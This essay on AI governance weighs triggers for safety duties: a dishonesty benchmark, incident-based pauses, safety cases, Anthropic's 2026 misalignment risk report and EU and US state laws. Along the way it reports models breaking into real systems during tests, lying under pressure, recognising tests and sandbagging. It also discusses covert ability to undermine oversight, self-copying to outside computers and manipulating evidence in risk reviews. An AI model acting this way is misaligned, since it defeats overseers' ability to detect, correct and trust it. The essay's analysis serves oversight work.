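xAI's August 2025 framework used propensity as a trigger. To deploy a model, the company required a dishonesty rate below one in two on a benchmark called MASK. The benchmark first finds out what a model believes by asking neutral questions, then puts it under pressure to say something else. If the model contradicts its earlier answers, this counts as a lie.

An outsider with access to the model can repeat the test, but a model that lies under pressure 49% of the time would pass. The developer could also train the model on similar questions, which might improve its score without making it more honest in other situations.

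A model's ability to recognise tests is a bigger problem for this trigger than for a trigger based on access. A model that lied in only 30% of the cases it recognised as tests would pass comfortably, even if it lied in 70% of comparable cases during ordinary use. The benchmark also misses a model that lies rarely and only about sabotage. The limit is the same whether the model writes advertising copy or controls a company's training systems.

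### Acting after an incident

An incident trigger responds to what a model has done, so nobody has to predict its behaviour. After the Hugging Face break-in, for example, OpenAI paused some training and kept its largest planned run on hold. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* links these measures to both the break-in and early evidence of Astra's hacking ability, so the case doesn't show what kind of incident would be enough by itself. A written rule could settle this by requiring a pause, until independent investigators report, after any unauthorised access to an outside system.

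An incident can trigger an automatic pause only after the developer finds it. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three cases in which its models had broken into real systems during tests. It had searched about 141,000 transcripts but missed another group of transcripts from models with internet access. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, it found a fourth case, which dated from January. A pause triggered by that case would have started about seven months late.

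Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts. A first scan selected 9.2 million for Claude to review, and that review found no further cases of similar severity. The search was broad, but a company that expected a finding to trigger a long pause would have less reason to look so widely. A misaligned model could also overlook evidence if its developer used it as the reviewer.

Developers could also dispute whether an incident counts as misalignment. In all four cases, the test instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. A company could blame the error alone, although the Mythos 5 case shows why that would be a mistake. An incident trigger works best when early failures are visible and reversible. It can't prevent a first catastrophe, and it may never activate if a model makes safety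 research slightly worse.

### An argument before training continues

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, whether or not they have detected a dangerous model. The paper's early guidelines cover technical safeguards, operational practices and investigations of misalignment incidents.

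Ideally, the documentation would amount to a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Other safety-critical industries already use such arguments. OpenAI applies the idea earlier, to training, but treats full safety cases as an aspiration. It says that matching the rigor of safety cases for aircraft or nuclear plants will be hard because each new level of AI capability brings new complexity. The company is still working on a framework to codify the practice.

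Under this design, the decision to continue training triggers the duty. The model can't prevent this by sandbagging, although it could distort the evidence used in the argument. The duty also applies before staff start using the finished model. Anthropic's regular risk reports, by comparison, can be up to six months apart.

A developer could define "frontier" narrowly, or treat a series of large changes as one run that it has already justified. More importantly, it could write a weak argument and approve it. Requiring documents adds little protection unless someone can reject them. Even a good argument for continuing a training run may not cover what happens when the developer later gives the model access to new systems.

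Because the duty to examine risk applies to every frontier run, the company will have to examine many models that turn out to be harmless. This is easier to justify than automatically pausing every run, since it mostly takes staff time. The company also doesn't have to declare a model dangerous before examining the risk, which should reduce the pressure to find no risk.

### Anthropic's argument of August 2026

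Anthropic's August 2026 risk report includes a long argument of this kind about misalignment, focused mainly on Claude Mythos 5 and the unreleased Model 2. Anthropic considers eight routes to catastrophe, including poor work on safety research, hidden flaws in code, corrupted training data, and a model copying itself to outside computers.

The argument starts with the claim that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to deliberately undermine the oversight Anthropic uses to assess and control them. If so, the company would probably notice a seriously misaligned model, and the lack of evidence of serious misalignment is reassuring. That lack of evidence means much less if the models do have strong covert capabilities.

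Anthropic then divides misalignment into three types:

| Type of misalignment | Anthropic's assessment | Would Anthropic prevent catastrophic harm? |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Present, but expected harm is low | Likely |
| Unknown and severe, across most situations | Very unlikely | Somewhat likely |
| Unknown and severe, only in certain contexts | Expected harm is low | Likely |

The known problems include the break-ins. Anthropic considers such behaviour concerning but interprets it mainly as excessive effort to complete a task, with no sign of a hidden hostile goal. It admits that deliberately poor work would be hard to detect. The company also published the report before examining transcripts from a separate incident involving Mythos 5 during testing by the UK's AI Security Institute.

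Anthropic gives four reasons for thinking that severe misalignment across most situations is very unlikely. It hadn't seen such misalignment in earlier models, and when researchers deliberately trained models to be misaligned, the bad behaviour was conspicuous. It also thinks that its training methods were unlikely to produce the problem, and that its alignment assessment would probably have revealed it. Individually, these reasons support weaker conclusions, such as "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

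The combined strength of these reasons depends on whether they are independent. Suppose someone starts with a 20% probability that a model is severely misaligned (odds of 1 to 4), and each reason divides the odds by three. Four independent reasons would reduce the probability to about 0.3%. But several of them assume that a misaligned model couldn't hide. If all four were the same reason in different words, the probability would fall only to 7.7%.

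Part of the argument that Anthropic would prevent harm is that if a model had to make many harmful attempts, staff would probably catch at least one and respond. Even with a 20% chance of catching each attempt, they would have an 89% chance of catching at least one out of ten. One successful attempt may be enough to cause irreversible harm, so Anthropic argues separately that it would probably stop the most likely irreversible threats before they caused a catastrophe.

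To cover what the three types leave out, Anthropic also argues that its eight routes are sufficient and that the risk of someone deliberately making a model misaligned is low. The claim about routes is hard to test because it depends on whether the company's staff have overlooked something.

Anthropic acknowledges that covert capabilities may be stronger than it believes, that models may recognise tests more often, and that dangerous traits may appear suddenly as models grow. The report also includes Claude's own review of the assessment. Such a review may reveal errors, but it can't be strong evidence that Claude is aligned. Anthropic warns in its policy of a related problem with more advanced AI models, which might do much of the analysis behind a risk assessment and manipulate the evidence.

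Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that may be misaligned, has examined similar reasoning in Anthropic's April report on Mythos Preview. Anthropic concluded that its assessment would probably have detected a consistently misaligned model. Redwood notes that these assessments aren't yet critical, because models at that level of capability seem unlikely to cause a catastrophe anyway. The quality of the assessment will matter much more once that changes.

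### METR's review

METR based its October review of this argument solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, without the other unpublished data it received for its review of the AI research section. From that version, the reviewers could judge whether the conclusions followed from the evidence described, but they could not independently check the evidence.

After comments from Anthropic, Jurkovic and colleagues made minor changes, mostly to wording, and kept all their conclusions. They had agreed to the review before Anthropic announced broader access for independent evaluators, and they expect different terms in future. Apollo Research wants outside evaluators to work inside companies with the same access as employees. This would help them check claims about internal use, where the model's permissions and the company's procedures matter as much as the model's test scores.

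### If nobody agrees on the probability

A risk threshold can, in principle, account for everything that a capability threshold omits, including propensity, access and the chance of stopping an attempt. But the developer needs a probability that the model has hidden goals, and there is no record of similar cases from which to calculate one. Anthropic changed its estimate from "very low" to "low" after the break-ins, which shows that an estimate can be revised in response to evidence but doesn't establish how many more incidents would make the risk unacceptable.

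Suppose the limit is a 0.1% chance that a model causes a catastrophe. Under the 0.3% estimate of severe misalignment, the limit allows about a one-in-three chance that a misaligned model would succeed, since 0.3% × 0.33 ≈ 0.1%. Under the 7.7% estimate, it allows only a 1.3% chance. A developer that chooses the estimate can pick the lower one and give the model far more access without appearing to break the limit.

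It may be easier to agree on a limit for the harm a model could do if it were misaligned. In the example, if restrictions on access reduced a misaligned model's chance of success to 1%, the total risk would be below 0.1% under either estimate. The two sides wouldn't need to agree about the model's goals, but they would still have to judge its abilities. Sandbagging could make those abilities look weaker than they are, so the restrictions would need a margin for abilities the tests missed.

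A risk limit is therefore more useful for deciding how much access a model can have than for detecting whether it is misaligned. How much people rely on the model and how much access it has are better triggers for requiring the analysis, because outsiders can check them before anyone agrees on how likely the model is to have hidden goals. After an incident, the developer should have to reconsider both the estimate and the model's permissions.

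## What sets off duties under AI laws

Lawmakers have mostly started with facts that outsiders can check even more easily than a model's access. The EU looks at how much computation went into a model, and California, New York and Illinois also look at its developer's revenue. These figures determine whom the law covers. The developer then sets its own capability thresholds, and the laws address risk through their definitions and enforcement powers.

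### The European presumption

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", including a duty to assess and reduce that risk. A model qualifies if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Because a model can't be tested before it exists, Article 51 presumes that it has such capabilities once its training has used more than 10^25 operations.

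A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing that threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, but the Commission can reject the argument. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, based on criteria such as test results, the quality of the training data and the number of business users. The threshold therefore determines whether the developer has to show that its model is an exception or the Commission has to show that the model should be designated.

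Reflection AI's first model illustrates why the compute threshold is a poor measure of danger. If reinforcement learning in the last few weeks of training took the model past the threshold, the company had to notify the European Commission, even if that training added no dangerous ability.

### Tiers in the Code of Practice

Developers can meet these duties by signing a voluntary Code of Practice. The relevant part of the Code, the European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), requires developers to define "systemic risk tiers" for each risk they identify. They must define measurable tiers in terms of model capabilities, and may add the model's propensities, risk estimates or other suitable measures. Tiers are compulsory for four named risks (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation). For other risks, developers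 can use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable.

A developer can use a risk estimate to supplement a capability when defining a tier, but not to replace it. A tier defined only as "adds 0.1 percentage points to the yearly chance of an epidemic" would not comply. The developer could add that estimate to a laboratory test. If a model reaches the tier by meeting either condition, the estimate makes the rule stricter. If the model must meet both, a low estimate can keep a very capable model out of the tier.

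At least one tier must lie beyond what the current model has reached. Suppose a developer's highest tier is significant help to novices, and its newest model reaches it. Without a further tier, later models could be far more dangerous without triggering any new requirements. The rule makes the developer describe the next tier before it has a finished model at that tier and a commercial reason to draw the line elsewhere. METR's (2025) template for companies that want to follow the Code includes a section on when the company expects to reach higher tiers. Anthropic had set itself a similar requirement, to define the tests for its next safety level in advance, but dropped it in 2025.

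The Code doesn't specify how far away the unreached tier should be. A developer could comply by setting a tier that no model would reach for years, which would give no useful warning.

Developers also choose how much risk to accept. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says they have to choose in advance, which keeps them from adjusting their tolerance to suit a release. A developer can still revise its framework, but it has to justify its tiers and leave a safety margin for weak tests, later improvements and safeguards that users get around.

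The Commission can also demand information, get access to models and order recalls, under powers that began on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Under the Act, it can require further safeguards if its own evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk. It could use that power against a developer whose tiers were too lenient, although neither the Act nor the Code sets a numerical limit on risk.

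### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 (full text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) has two triggers, one based on training compute and the other on revenue. A company becomes a "frontier developer" when it starts training a model that will use more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European figure. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A frontier developer is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. Counting affiliates prevents a rich company from avoiding the revenue trigger by moving its AI laboratory into a subsidiary with no sales.

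Only large frontier developers have to publish a safety framework, which must describe how they define and assess thresholds for capabilities "that could pose a catastrophic risk". The law sets numerical thresholds for the severity of a catastrophic risk but not for its likelihood. It defines the term as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in property damage.

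The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. Oddly, an AI agent's attack on companies that caused $5 billion in damage would fit the definition if a gang left the agent to act by itself, but apparently not if gang members closely supervised it.

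SB 53 makes a company's voluntary threshold enforceable, because a company that breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The state can also sue over materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith. But no provision lets an official reject a threshold for being too high, and the company can change its threshold at any time if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

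This gives companies a reason to be vague. A company can easily break a threshold such as "a 10-point rise in laboratory success", but it is much harder to establish in court what "significant help" means. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes the law as trusting companies to design their own practices while the government verifies their claims. California still has to decide, among other things, how detailed the frameworks must be.

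The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, goes a little further. It has the same size triggers and definition of catastrophic risk, but the framework must describe "in detail" how the developer handles its thresholds, and penalties rise to $3 million for repeat violations. A new state office can write rules to implement the law and add reporting requirements. The office could perhaps object that a framework is too vague, but it has no express power to object that a clearly written threshold is too lenient.

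An earlier version of the RAISE Act covered models that had both used more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million in computation, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The bill that legislators passed in 2025 also barred large developers from deploying a model if doing so would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". This was a risk threshold without a number, and the final text has no similar provision.

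*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that Illinois's law is the first in any state to require independent annual audits. The House passed it by 110 votes to none, and the governor signed it on 6 July 2026. The framework and audit duties start in 2028, a year after the rest of the law.

Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor sees unredacted documents and can't have a financial interest in the developer. The auditor mainly reports whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the law, including by following its own framework. The auditor could therefore find that the developer tested its model badly, but has no authority to decide that the developer chose the wrong threshold.

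| Law | Who is covered | What it requires of thresholds | Can an official reject a weak one? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Models above 10^25 operations, plus any the Commission designates | Under the Code, measurable capability tiers, one of them not yet reached | Indirectly, if the Commission has serious concerns about the model's risk |
| California SB 53 | Above 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue | A published description | No |
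| New York RAISE Act | Same | A detailed published description | Not expressly |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same | A published description, with yearly audits of compliance | No |

### One developer under all four laws

A hypothetical company with $2 billion in revenue trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations. Its framework requires stronger filters if AI help raises the share of novices who complete a set of laboratory tasks by 10 percentage points. In the company's trial, the share rises by 9 points, with a 95% range from 4 to 14.

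In California, the company's duties began when it started the training run. It has to publish its framework, summarise its risk assessments when it releases the model, and regularly send the state a summary of any assessment of the risks from internal use. But the law doesn't require stronger filters, because the result of 9 is below the company's threshold of 10. If the result had been 11, the company would have had to add the filters or risk a penalty of up to $1 million, which is 0.05% of its revenue. It could instead have raised the threshold to 15 and published its reasons.

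New York would require more detail about the threshold and a disclosure statement filed with the state, but it would not require the filters either. In Illinois, from 2028, an auditor could read the records of the trial. Suppose the framework promised that participants would use a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests, but staff gave them the ordinary version. The auditor could report this, and a new trial might produce a result of 12. If the company had run the trial properly, the result of 9 would stand.

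The near miss matters most in Europe. The model is far above the compute threshold, so the company has to notify the Commission. If the company has signed the Code, it also needs a safety margin, and a trial whose range reaches 14 leaves little margin. The company would have to run a larger trial, add the filters, or argue convincingly that the risk is acceptable without them.

Now suppose the model still adds 9 points, but the company's revenue is only $400 million. In all three states, the company no longer has to publish thresholds, although it must still publish basic information about the model and report critical safety incidents. If it had also used only 5 × 10^25 operations to train a model that adds the same 9 points, the state laws wouldn't apply at all, but the European presumption still would.

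### What the government would have to prove

None of the three states can block a model simply because it is too dangerous. Several federal proposals would go further. The most modest, a bipartisan draft of the Great American AI Act, would have the government license and oversee private auditors for large developers, according to DLA Piper (2026).

Anthropic circulated its own bill in Congress, and Politico published it in October 2026. According to The Next Web, evaluators would not need a licence under the bill, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

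Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has publicly called for a lower bar for government intervention. In June, his *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared AI with cars, aircraft and drugs. He argued that the authorities should block or reverse a release if a model did not "meet high standards of safety", according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Under that approach, the government would have to show only that the model had failed to meet a standard.

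The Anthropic CEO's November principles use a different test. In *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, Stanton (2026) quotes him as wanting the government to be able to block models that present "an unacceptable risk to the public". This power would cover training and internal use as well as commercial releases, and officials would have to follow a defined administrative process. They wouldn't need to show that a catastrophe was imminent, but someone would have to decide how much risk is unacceptable.

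The November principles also include two triggers that don't depend on proof of danger. A company would have to assess the risk whenever it began training a new frontier model or started using one internally. If a model had "significantly greater capabilities" than before, the company might also have to wait before using it to improve later models. The first trigger is easy to apply, but the second would need a definition of "significantly". The disagreement over whether Anthropic had doubled its pace of research suggests that this definition would be hard to write.

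Another American proposal is for the government to rank models on a hazard scale based on biosafety levels. Officials would have to prove what a model can do, but not how many people might misuse it. That would be easier than proving imminence. However, a developer could dispute the tests, and the level alone wouldn't show whether the safeguards were good enough.

Suppose evaluators estimate that releasing a model would create a 2% yearly chance of an epidemic that kills 100,000 people, or 2,000 expected deaths a year. The company's lawyers could plausibly argue that no catastrophe is imminent, because the chance of at least one epidemic would take about 34 years to reach 50% (1 − 0.98^34 ≈ 0.5). An agency applying Amodei's November test could block the release if it considered 2% unacceptable. The 2% wouldn't affect the model's level on a hazard scale.

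The government's burden would be lightest if the company had to prove that its model was safe. *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) describes a scheme in which a company must halt development if outside auditors find its safety argument unconvincing. Westover opposes the scheme, partly because blocking releases may come too late. For example, thieves could steal a company's methods even if it never released a dangerous model. Westover also argues that nobody yet knows how to make a compelling case that a very capable model is safe. Auditors would therefore have to rely on unprincipled judgements, under heavy pressure to approve, and companies could carry on as before with official approval.

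This second objection is good, but it applies to the November test too, since an agency can't judge whether a risk is unacceptable without some way of assessing it. If nobody can assess the risk well, the result will usually depend on who has the burden of proof. The imminence standard puts a very heavy burden on the government. A court might reasonably require such proof before closing a factory that could reopen a week later. But the standard is a poor one for open weights, because once the danger is imminent, it may be too late to recall the copies.

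### The dispute over compute

The main argument for compute triggers is that a company can find out whether a law applies before it has a model to test, because it plans its training run months ahead and knows roughly how much computation it will use. Outsiders can check the figure using records of the chips and the run. SB 53 directs California's Department of Technology, when it recommends changes to definitions, to favour ones that are simple, let companies know early whether the law covers them, and let outsiders verify the answer.

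Experts surveyed by Schuett and colleagues disagreed about what compute thresholds should do. Supporters said the thresholds were easy to measure and verify, while critics said companies could get around them and they would quickly become ineffective. But the experts widely agreed that compute alone shouldn't determine whether a risk is unacceptable. These four laws instead use compute to decide which companies have to examine their models, so a company whose model is flagged unnecessarily has to do some paperwork and testing but can still release it.

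False negatives are a bigger problem, and they get worse with time. Suppose better methods cut the computation needed for a given ability by a factor of three each year, the rate in Cotra's example. An ability that takes 10^26 operations today would then take:

- 3.3 × 10^25 in a year
- 1.1 × 10^25 in two years
- 3.7 × 10^24 in three years

On these assumptions, new models with that ability could fall outside the American laws almost immediately and outside the European presumption within three years. Developers can also train a small model on a larger one's answers. The American definitions don't mention the computation used to train the larger model, so the small one might stay well below the threshold.

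If lawmakers kept lowering the training compute threshold, the law would cover more and more harmless models. Relying on capability instead would require testing every model to find out which ones the law covers. The European approach is a better compromise because the Commission can designate a dangerous model below the threshold. However, the Commission must first learn that the model exists, which is difficult if the developer has no duty to report it.

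The American laws grant no such power to designate. California's legislators acknowledged in SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require further legislation. The Department of Technology must review the law's definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, but it can only make recommendations. Until legislators act on them, a company could train a model with fewer than 10^26 operations, discover that it helps novices make a virus, and have no duty under SB 53 to tell the state.
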